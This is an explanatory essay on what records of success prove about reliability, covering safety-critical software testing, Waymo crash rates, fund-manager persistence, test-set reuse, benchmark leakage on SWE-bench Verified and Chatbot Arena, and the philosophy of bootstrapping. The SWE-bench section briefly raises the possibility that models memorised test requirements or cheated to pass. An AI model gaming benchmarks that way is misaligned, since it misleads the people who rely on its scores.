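Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely have to act. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has many chances to fail in a single hour. If a system instead receives one input a day, and a tester can run and check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. The emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor is also idle most of the time. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software in nuclear plants fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can support that figure with about 30,000 failure-free demands, provided the simulated emergencies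 resemble real ones.

### Where strong prior grounds might come from

One source of prior confidence is the developers' track record. If a development method has produced n systems and all of them met the requirement, an observer who initially knew nothing about the method's success rate should give the next system a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it too. After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 11/12, or about 92%. The remaining 8% chance of falling short is far too high for aircraft software. The calculation also assumes that somebody knows the first ten systems met the requirement, which would have taken a very long time to establish.

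Engineers can also install two programs written by separate teams, so that the system fails only when both do. If each program fails once in 100,000 inputs and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10 billion. Testing can confirm each program's own rate, but Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini explain that independence is unlikely even when the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each program fails on one in 100 of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each still fails once in 100,000 inputs, but they fail together once in 10 million, a thousand times as often as if their failures were independent.

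Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheaper computing now lets testers simulate far longer runs. But an error in the simulator, or in whatever decides that an output is correct, can make a million successes worthless as evidence. They also deny having set a fixed limit on the reliability that anyone can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. Meanwhile, the requirements had grown stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor had needed a failure probability of one in 10 million demands, and a proposed British reactor needed one in a billion.

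Some engineers concluded instead that regulators should drop the numbers and insist on good practice. They argued that if nobody can demonstrate a rate of one in a billion, asking for it wastes money and tempts people to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini answer that someone still has to decide which practices are good enough, which means asking how often systems built that way cause accidents. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

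### What 271 million driverless miles support

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied the failure-free calculation to self-driving cars, treating each mile as one case. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than this, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected at the 2013 rate. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher.

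Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could drive the distance needed to assess its cars' death rate before putting them into service. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven almost that far while carrying paying passengers. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes behind the figure |
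|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 180 |
| An airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 |

*The rates are Waymo's; the last column follows from them and from the reductions it reports.*

The claim about injuries is well supported. With about 180 crashes, chance alone makes Waymo's rate uncertain by roughly 15% either way, far less than the 82% gap between it and the human rate. The human rate is less certain because it is adjusted upward for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Waymo does the analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles,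 which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The size of the benefit is less certain than its existence. Waymo announced in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. "At least" allows for crashes that would have hurt several people, but 841 is itself an estimate of the crashes avoided. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, it falls to about 510.

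Waymo's cars have had only three crashes with a serious injury or death, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true rate is nearly three times the observed rate, it is still about 85% below the human rate. So the record supports the claim that Waymo has fewer of these crashes than human drivers, when serious injuries and deaths are counted together.

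Waymo's mileage is barely enough to assess deaths on their own. At the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have no deaths about 5% of the time, and no more than one about 21% of the time. Zero deaths would only just support the claim that Waymo is no deadlier than average. One death would raise the upper limit on its death rate to about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes, and it acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark, because it includes motorcyclists and rural highways, whereas Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas. If the right benchmark were half as high, Waymo would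 need twice the miles to support the same claim.

For deaths, then, Waymo has to rely partly on other evidence. It reports simulating fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Littlewood and Strigini ask for this kind of prior grounds for confidence, and its strength depends on how accurately the simulation reproduces the crashes.

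### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may have good grounds for some prior confidence but be unable to justify a whole distribution over failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood helped to develop, uses only the beliefs the assessor can defend. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain the procedure in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. The assessor states a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the software meets its target. Many distributions fit that belief, so the assessor updates all of them on the test results and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

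For a run without failures, the worst distribution is easy to find. Say the target is one failure in 10,000 cases, the assessor is 90% confident that the software meets it, and the claim at issue is that the software fails in no more than 1% of cases. The least favourable way to spread the 90% is to put it all exactly at the target, where a good system is least likely to produce a perfect run. The least favourable way to spread the other 10% is to put it just above 1%, where a bad system is most likely to produce one. After n successes, the assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

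0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 76 successes, whereas the rule of three requires 299. The difference comes entirely from the prior confidence. An assessor who starts at 50% instead of 90% needs 296 successes.

When the claim is as strict as the target, the same formula gives a guaranteed confidence of at most 90%, however many successes are observed. In the worst-case distribution, good systems are right at the limit and bad ones are just beyond it, so both produce perfect runs almost equally often. To guarantee more confidence than that, the assessor has to claim something weaker than what the developers aimed for.

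### Doubt about independence

All of these calculations rely on the i.i.d. assumption, which is hard to satisfy. Waymo's miles, for example, cover several years, five metropolitan areas, and successive software and hardware releases. The company could analyse each release separately, but each estimate would then be based on fewer miles and have a wider margin of error.

Salako and Muhammad find that even a small doubt about independence can greatly reduce the confidence that a run of correct outputs supports, and that a longer run does not fix this. In their model, the chance of a failure can depend on what happened in the previous case, and the assessor has some confidence, but not certainty, that the cases are independent. As failure-free cases accumulate, the guaranteed confidence rises at first, then falls, and approaches zero in the long run.

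A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why. An assessor considers three possibilities:

- With probability 90%, the system is good and fails independently once in 10,000 cases.
- With probability 9%, it is poor and fails independently in just over 1% of cases.
- With probability 1%, its failures come in spells. It fails on every case during a bad spell, which is 5% of the time, and never fails in between. The good spells last longer than any test.

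The assessor wants to claim that the system fails in no more than 1% of cases, which is true only if it is good.

| Successes so far, with no failures | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 97% |
| 50,000 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% |

The first thousand successes nearly rule out the poor system. As the perfect run continues, the good system also becomes unlikely, because it should have failed about ten times in 100,000 cases. A system in a long good spell could easily produce such a run, so the assessor's confidence shifts to that possibility, which started with a probability of 1%.

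The collapse depends on leaving out a fourth possibility, that the system is nearly perfect. If the assessor moves 10 of the initial 90 percentage points to a system that fails once in 10 million cases, confidence after 100,000 successes is about 91% instead of 0.4%. Conservative inference ignores this possibility unless the assessor can give grounds for it, because it always uses the worst distribution that fits the stated beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that careful design and proofs about a program could provide such grounds, because they are evidence that the program may have no faults, rather than evidence that its failure rate is below a particular number. A few percentage points of justified belief in a faultless program can therefore matter more than many additional tests.

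### Records that leave out the kind of failure

Salako and Muhammad's main result, published in August 2026, is about what happens after something goes wrong. They consider a monitor in a self-driving car that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Some logs record which failure occurred, while less detailed ones record only that the monitor failed.

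Until the monitor fails, assessors need the same number of successes whether their log is detailed or coarse. In one of the paper's scenarios, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor with the detailed log then needs about 10 trillion more successes to get back to 95% confidence. With the coarse log, the same calculation gives about a thousandth of that number, even though the monitor and its history are the same.

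The assessor needs more correct outputs with the detailed log because a good monitor may be much less prone to one kind of failure than to the other. For example, the assessor's prior beliefs may allow for a good monitor whose rare failures are all needless interventions. That monitor can't have produced a log that shows a missed danger, so such a failure is strong evidence of a bad monitor. If the log shows only "one failure", a good monitor could have produced it, and the assessor's confidence recovers quickly. Someone who takes the worst distribution that fits the coarse log may be less cautious than they think, because the guarantee covers only the evidence used in the calculation.

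How much this matters depends on what the assessor can rule out. The figure of 10 trillion assumes evidence that neither kind of failure is rarer than one in a quadrillion decisions. If the assessor can set a minimum rate only for the two kinds combined, a single failure of known type reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no later run of successes restores it. These are worst cases. Salako and Muhammad claim only that the assessor's evidence doesn't exclude such a lopsided monitor, not that anyone should believe the monitor is like that.

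For an assessor who has only the coarse log, they recommend calculating the confidence for every possible mix of failures and reporting the lowest. With two unexplained failures, the possible mixes are two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each. It is usually better to go back to the recordings and find out which mix occurred.

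## Selected successes and reused tests

The calculations so far assume that someone picked the method before seeing its results, but people often pick a method because its results were good. Suppose 1,024 people each forecast ten coin tosses by guessing. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one of them will, and there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If someone then picks a forecaster who has a perfect record, that forecaster will still have no skill.

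Ten correct forecasts are still evidence of skill. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time gets ten in a row with a probability of 0.60, which is 613 times the probability of doing so by guessing. If only one forecaster in a thousand is skilled, a perfect record raises the probability of skill to about 38%. An observer who knows of no other forecasters, and so mistakenly starts from even odds, will reach 99.8%. This observer could have learned that skill is rare by seeing the other 1,023 records.

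The problem is worse when forecasters choose which of their own forecasts to publish. Someone who guesses forty coin tosses will almost certainly get at least ten right, and can publish only those ten. A skilled forecaster could publish the same record, so the record is almost no evidence of skill.

### The best of many methods

Suppose a developer scores 20 methods on the same 100 cases, and every method is truly 70% accurate. If the methods make their mistakes independently, the highest score will average between 78% and 79%. On a fresh set of 100 cases, the method that got that score will average 70%. Even without any cheating, the highest score is biased upward, although each score taken alone is an unbiased estimate. A larger test reduces this bias. With 10,000 cases, the highest of the 20 scores will average just under 71%.

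Hoeffding's bound extends easily to this situation. With n test cases, the chance that at least one of k scores is off by ε or more is at most k times the limit for a single score. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for the margin gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 cases and a 5% risk, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one method and 2.3 points for 1,000 methods. A million methods would raise it only to 3 points. Trying many methods therefore widens the margin only slightly, provided the developer has a large test set, fixes the list of methods before seeing any scores, and counts the discarded methods. In the example with 20 methods and 100 cases, the margin is 18 points, so a top score of 78% is compatible with a true accuracy of 70%.

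Picking the highest-scoring method can still make sense, because when methods really differ, that method is probably better than average. But its score probably exaggerates how good it is.

### Fund managers

Investors choose fund managers from many candidates based on past returns. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues checked how often good returns continue. Of the 505 actively managed US share funds in the top quarter in 2021, none stayed there for all of the next four years. If each year's ranking were random, about two would have. Of the 1,010 funds in the top half, 7.9% stayed there every year, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance.

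The results look very different over a shorter period. Of the 521 funds in the top quarter in 2023, about 172, or a third, were still there in both 2024 and 2025, whereas one in sixteen would be expected by chance. Skill could explain this, but it is more likely that funds with similar holdings rise and fall together, so when one kind of share does well for a few years, every manager who holds it looks talented. Among funds that invest in large companies, only 6% of those in the top quarter for the three years to the end of 2022 were in the top quarter for the following three years, while 49% of those in the bottom quarter moved to the top quarter. Neither steady skill nor independent luck would produce such a reversal. If the funds' results are linked in this way, the 172 funds represent far fewer than 172 independent successes.

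Some past records do seem to help predict later results. Of 38 high-yield bond funds in the top quarter for the five years to 2020, 47% were in the top quarter again for the next five. This could be due to skill, low fees or a consistent level of risk-taking. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which published the figures, has a commercial interest in the subject because it licenses its indices to funds that compete with these managers.

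S&P's figures include funds that later closed, which makes a large difference. Among US share funds in the bottom quarter for the five years to 2020, 23% closed or merged with another fund in the following five years, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter. An investor who looks up the ten-year records of funds on sale today will therefore see too few of those that performed badly. Statisticians call this survivorship bias. It occurs even when nobody hides a failure, because failed funds drop off the list.

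### Why a test set works only once

Grote and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, a developer can use a test set only once. The correction for k methods requires the developer to have listed the methods before seeing any results. A developer who sees a score, adjusts the method and tests again doesn't meet this requirement, because the new method depends on the particular cases in the test.

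Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the danger with pure noise. They generated 20,000 cases, each with random values for 10,000 variables and a label that was in effect a coin toss, and split them equally into training data and a test set. A simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training data, checked them on the test set, and kept those for which the correlation held in both halves. The analyst then predicted each case's label by a vote of the 500 most strongly correlated variables. The predictions were right for more than 63% of the test cases, although no rule can be right more than half the time on new ones.

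Each of the 500 variables agreed with the test labels slightly more than half the time, and only by luck. Because the analyst had selected them for that agreement, their small advantages added up when their votes were combined. Treating the experiment as 10,001 separate evaluations on the test set gives a margin of 2.5 points, but the final score was 13 points too high. The formula fails here because the analyst hadn't specified the voting rule beforehand and built it from variables chosen using the test labels.

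One remedy is to tell the analyst less about each test result. After ten yes-or-no answers, an analyst who follows a fixed plan can reach at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different methods, so a correction for 1,024 methods covers whichever one the analyst tries next. An exact score on 10,000 cases provides as much information as about 13 yes-or-no answers, so a long series of exact scores soon makes the correction too large to be useful.

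Dwork and colleagues' main remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the test set. The analyst submits a method, and the program compares the method's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the test set. If the two are close, the program returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that the test accuracy is close to it. Otherwise, the program returns the test accuracy with a small random error added. It also randomly varies the cut-off for what counts as close, and it stops answering after a set number of disagreements.

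The random errors keep any single test case from having much effect on the answers, so the analyst can't fit a method to the peculiarities of individual cases. This idea comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's personal data. In the experiment with pure noise, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting, which means fitting a method to chance patterns in the data. When 20 of the 10,000 variables were related to the label, the analyst still found a good rule.

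In theory, the number of methods that Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as few of them overfit the training data. But its answers are less exact than ordinary scores, and the experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. Someone also has to keep the test cases hidden from the analyst, which is impossible once they are public.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

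By the late 2010s, researchers had spent years comparing image-recognition models on the same public photographs from the ImageNet collection. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of this reuse by testing existing models on 10,000 new photographs, which they gathered by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original photographs.

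The ranking of the models hardly changed, even though this looks like the noise experiment on a much larger scale. If years of tuning had produced the high scores, the top models should have benefited most from it and lost the most on new photographs, but they lost slightly less than the others. Each one-point improvement on the old test went with an improvement of slightly more than one point on the new one.

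Recht and his colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably somewhat harder. Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the fall to how Recht's team had matched the new photographs to the old. The team had asked people whether each photograph showed the object on its label, but it had only a few judgements per photograph, and chance variation in those judgements let in harder photographs than intended. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall unexplained.

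Mania and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, explain why so much reuse did so little harm. Image models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them is far less likely to produce a misleadingly high score by chance than testing a thousand independent models. The old test therefore remained good for comparing models, even though a model's score on it was a poor guide to its score on the new photographs.

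### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, submit a request, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies enter many versions of a model privately and publish only the result they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta entered before releasing its Llama 4 models.

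To see how much scores vary by chance, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is not surprising, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places without improving its model. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

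Companies have a legitimate reason to test several versions, since they want to release the one people like best. They can do this without hiding the other scores, and Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they acknowledge having entered models themselves.

They also showed that a developer can fit a model to a test without seeing its questions. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit for other tasks was limited, so the model did improve, but mainly at the kind of request that people make on Arena.

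### Leaked questions and SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests programming ability with 500 real problems from public software projects. A model reads the description of a problem and changes the code, and automatic tests check the result. The problems and the programmers' original solutions are on the internet, where AI companies collect training data. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

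OpenAI had become suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this setting had probably been added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google about every task. Each of the three could reproduce parts of the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's model did this for one task when given only the task's identification number.

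Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects to estimate how much remembering answers had raised the models' scores. They reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote parts of it, without changing what the software did. The success rates of the four models they tested fell by between 6 and 14.4 percentage points. The disguise might have caused this drop by making the work harder, so they also applied it to problems reported after the models' release. Success rates held up on those problems, although the models needed more steps.

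This is good evidence that familiarity raised the scores. But most of the models' successes remained when the problems were disguised, which suggests that those successes didn't depend on familiarity. The effect may be larger or smaller for other models, and a disguised problem may still be recognisable.

Scores kept rising after OpenAI's announcement. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a best result of 97% on 1 September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. OpenAI's own review had found serious flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks and described those tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the best model or human. A model that scores 97% solves 485 tasks, which must include at least 67 of those 82 if the tests were the same. The score doesn't show whether the model remembered what the tests required, guessed it from each project's conventions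 or found a way to cheat.

According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened the benchmark for tasks that its model seemed to have memorised and left them out of its headline score. OpenAI instead recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less leakage, but then withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the retraction came on 8 July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation, and that OpenAI considered almost 30% of SWE-bench Pro broken.

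Still, a high score on an old test can be genuine. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether AI systems can rerun the code behind scientific papers and reproduce the results. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that a system could solve by a shortcut. After they repaired or replaced these, the best system solved all 39 tasks in the revised test. They also tried 12 systems on 19 tasks drawn mainly from engineering, physics and economics, most of which the original test had not covered. All 12 solved at least 84%, and two solved every task. Nineteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but a system that had merely learned the old test would probably have done much worse.

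### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a general account of what goes wrong when people select their successes or reuse their tests. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and later work, she argues that a good result supports a claim only if it comes from a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have given a worse result if the claim were false.

Suppose a method scores 78 out of 100 on a test of the claim that it is more than 70% accurate. If a developer chose the method in advance and its true accuracy were exactly 70%, it would score at least 78 only about 5% of the time, so the test is fairly severe. If the developer instead picked the highest scorer of 20 methods, all 70% accurate, the chance of a score that high would be more than 60%, so the same score would hardly test the claim. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' disguised projects test programming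 skill more severely than the originals, because a model that relied on memory would probably have done worse on them.

Critics object that severity leaves out how plausible the claim was to begin with. Colin Howson, a Bayesian philosopher, pressed this point with examples of rare conditions. The objection also applies to the forecasters. Guessing would produce ten correct calls only once in 1,024 attempts, so a forecaster we chose in advance who makes ten correct calls has passed a severe test of skill. But if only one forecaster in a thousand is skilled, the chance that this one is skilled is still only 38%. Mayo replies that the share of skilled people in a group doesn't measure how well this person's skill has stood up to testing. She is right, but someone deciding whether to pay for the next forecast needs to know that chance. Severity is most helpful when nobody knows the starting probability,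 as is usual with a new method, because we can often still calculate how likely a bad method was to pass.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long disputed whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from accommodating one that its author already knew and built the theory to fit. Coin tosses illustrate the case for prediction. If one person correctly predicts 99 tosses and another writes down the same 99 results after seeing them, we would trust only the first person's prediction of the hundredth.

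John Maynard Keynes thought it irrelevant whether a theory came before or after the facts, because the logical relation between them is the same either way. It would be odd if a physicist could weaken the evidence for a theory by reading the data before proposing it.

John Worrall agrees that dates don't matter in themselves, but he thinks it matters how the theorist used the facts. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein's general relativity gave the right shift in 1915, and physicists rightly counted this in its favour, because the theory had no number that he could adjust to produce the answer. By contrast, a creationist can explain any fossil by saying that God created the rocks with that fossil inside. Fossils explained this way don't support creationism, because it would have fitted any others equally well.

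Worrall allows that facts used to fit a theory can still support a narrower claim. Someone who accepts the wave theory of light can calculate the wavelength from the spacing of the bright bands in an experiment. Given the wave theory, the bands are good evidence for that wavelength, but not for the theory itself. On this view, a leaked test question is like the bands. It helped set the model's adjustable numbers, so a correct answer to it gives little reason to trust the model on other questions.

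In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober defend a more limited advantage for prediction. They imagine two scientists fitting curves to data that contain random errors. Penny builds her theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we know nothing else, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, whereas Annie's close fit might come from following the random errors.

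However, Penny has the advantage only when we don't know whether Annie took proper care not to overfit. If we can see that she did, her theory may be the better one, because she had more data. One way to check for overfitting is the Akaike information criterion, which takes the logarithm of the probability of the data under the fitted theory and subtracts one for each adjustable number. A curve with three extra adjustable numbers must raise that logarithm by more than three to score better than the simpler curve.

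This seems the most convincing account of the dispute, and it explains why machine learning relies so heavily on test sets. A large neural network may predict well even with a vast number of adjustable parameters, so counting them doesn't reveal whether it has overfitted. Until someone finds a better way to inspect how such a model fits its data, developers are like people who know nothing about Annie's methods, and they need to test the model on new cases.

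## Checking that the outputs are correct

Anyone testing a method on new cases has to know the right answers. The developer of a spam filter needs emails with correct labels, and a weather service needs to know whether it rained. This knowledge usually comes from some other method. If it comes from the method being tested, that method can have a perfect record even when its outputs are wrong.

### Roxanne's gas gauge

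The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave the standard example in 2000. Roxanne believes whatever her car's gas gauge shows. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has never checked it and has no evidence about it either way. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out her reasoning on a day when the needle points to full:

1. On this occasion, the gauge reads "F".
2. On this occasion, the tank is full.
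3. So on this occasion, the reading matches the contents of the tank.

She repeats this on many other days and arrives at the third line whatever the gauge reads. She then notes that the reading has matched the tank every time and concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable.

Each step looks sound. Roxanne can see the needle, so she is justified in believing the first line. She gets the second from a reliable gauge, which is all that process reliabilism requires. The third follows logically from the other two, and generalising from many cases is ordinary induction. Yet she seems to have established that the gauge is reliable by looking only at the gauge. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most think no one can learn anything this way.

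If the needle had been stuck at "F", Roxanne would still have recorded a match every day. She was certain to get a perfect record whether or not the gauge worked, so the record isn't evidence either way. Checking the tank with a dipstick would test the gauge, because a stuck gauge's reading would soon differ from the dipstick's.

That explains why Roxanne's record is poor evidence, but reliabilism still seems to imply that her conclusion is justified. Titelbaum points out that nobody defends reliabilism in quite this simple form. Goldman, for example, added that a person's other evidence can defeat a justification, but Roxanne has no evidence against the gauge. The problem doesn't depend on induction either. If she somehow knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, she needs only one reading to deduce that it is always right.

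Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects many theories besides reliabilism. In *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (2010), he imagines testing his own colour vision with a set of cards. The first card looks red, so he believes it is red and concludes that his colour vision worked. He repeats this with the other cards and infers that his colour vision is reliable. Many philosophers who reject reliabilism accept that a card's looking red justifies believing it is red, unless there is reason for doubt. If they don't also require prior grounds for trusting colour vision, they have no obvious way to block the argument.

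Cohen allows that he would learn a little from the cards. If their colours had kept changing as he looked, he would have had reason to doubt his eyes. But someone who always saw red things as green would pass the test just as easily.

James van Cleve warned in 2003 that scepticism follows if a source can justify beliefs only for someone who already has grounds for thinking it reliable. We seem to need observations to find out whether perception is reliable, but under this rule we couldn't trust any observation until we had found out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains why turning to another source doesn't help. We would need grounds for thinking that source reliable too, and because we have a limited number of sources, we would eventually have to rely on one a second time.

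Cohen answers that we have grounds for trusting perception before we look at anything. Without seeing a card, he can suppose that it looks red, infer that it is red, and conclude that if it looks red, it is red. On this view the bootstrapping argument has no bad step, but it gives him no new support. Van Cleve objects in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* (2015) that the experience of a card looking red is what justifies the belief that it is red, and someone who merely supposes that it looks red isn't having that experience. Cohen defended his answer in *Suppositional reasoning and perceptual justification* (2016).

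Van Cleve's warning applies most strongly to perception, memory and reasoning, which we can't check without using them. Roxanne, however, can check her gauge with a dipstick. Someone can insist on an outside check for gauges, forecasters and computer programs without having to doubt everything, even though they rely on eyesight to read the results.

### Two diagnoses

One explanation of what goes wrong is that Roxanne's investigation could not have counted against the gauge. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation, defined as one where the investigator beforehand has no justification for the claim, knows that the investigation won't justify denying it, and knows that the investigation will justify the claim if it is true.

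He illustrates this with a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man and wants to know whether it is true. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and otherwise to invent convincing ones. The jester talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. The king still has no justification for believing the rumour, because his order ensured that he would hear nothing against it.

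Hilary Kornblith defends reliabilism with a related diagnosis, which Weatherson (2012) examines in *The Temporal Generality Problem*. Kornblith looks at Roxanne's whole procedure, which amounts to deciding whether a device is accurate by trusting its own readings. That procedure would approve nearly any device, so it is unreliable and her conclusion isn't justified.

Weatherson agrees that a reliabilist should say this, but it leaves the puzzle of how three reliable steps (reading the needle, believing this gauge and deducing obvious consequences) can make an unreliable process. Roxanne's belief that the gauge was accurate results from both a short, reliable process of deduction and a long, unreliable one, and reliabilism doesn't specify which process to judge the belief by. This is another form of the generality problem. Restricting what she may deduce doesn't easily solve it, because the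 restriction would also have to cover conclusions such as "either the gauge was accurate or it will snow tomorrow".

Banning no-lose investigations would also still allow some worthless ones. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* describes a fortune teller who asks his crystal ball whether crystal balls are reliable. The answer is yes. It could have been no, so he could have lost, but the answer still gives him no reason to trust the ball. Similarly, if Roxanne's gauge had a warning light that came on in only one out of a million broken gauges, her investigation could reveal a broken gauge, but she would be hardly better off. She needs a severe test, meaning one that a bad gauge would probably fail.

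Jonathan Weisberg thinks the problem with Roxanne's argument is that it contains feedback. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a person infers intermediate claims from premises, then infers a conclusion from those claims. Feedback occurs when the intermediate claims make the conclusion more probable than the premises did.

A numerical example shows how this works. Suppose the gauge has five possible readings, and Roxanne's brother refills the tank to a random level each day. The gauge is equally likely to be perfect or to be broken in a way that produces random readings. Three readings alone leave the probability that it is perfect at 50%, because any three readings are equally likely either way. Now add the tank level on each of the three days, and suppose that all three match. A broken gauge would match three times in a row with a probability of (1/5)³, or 1 in 125, so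 the probability that the gauge is perfect rises to

1 / (1 + 1/125) ≈ 99.2%

The whole increase in probability comes from the tank levels. If Roxanne measured them with a dipstick, they are new evidence and the 99.2% is justified. If she inferred them from the readings, they add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 50%.

This is probably what most people have in mind when they complain that she used the gauge to check itself.

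The ban on feedback has problems of its own. Cohen objects that it would let him believe that a card looks red and is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its real one, although the second belief follows from the first. Weisberg could apply the ban only to inductive arguments, but then it wouldn't stop someone who had learned from an oracle that ten successes in a row guarantee reliability, because that person could deduce the conclusion. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* adds that the ban doesn't exclude the crystal ball's testimony about itself either. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, think a blanket ban is unwarranted and argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough.

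Checking a source against itself can expose random errors but not constant ones. If Roxanne's gauge read full, then empty, then half full during one short drive, she would know that something was wrong. A steady fall in the readings is therefore weak evidence that the gauge works. But the readings would fall just as steadily if they were always a gallon too high. To detect that error, she needs a source that doesn't share it.

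### Language models as graders

Developers face Roxanne's problem when they have a language model grade outputs for which they have no answer key. Suppose a model answers four-option questions and is right 80% of the time. A grader answers each question too, and marks the first model correct whenever the two agree. If the grader always gives the same answers as the first model, the score is 100%, whatever the true accuracy. If the grader is also 80% accurate but makes its mistakes independently, spread evenly over the wrong options, the score is

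0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3 ≈ 65%

The true accuracy is 80% in both cases. The score depends heavily on how often the two models make the same mistakes, which nobody can determine from their agreement alone.

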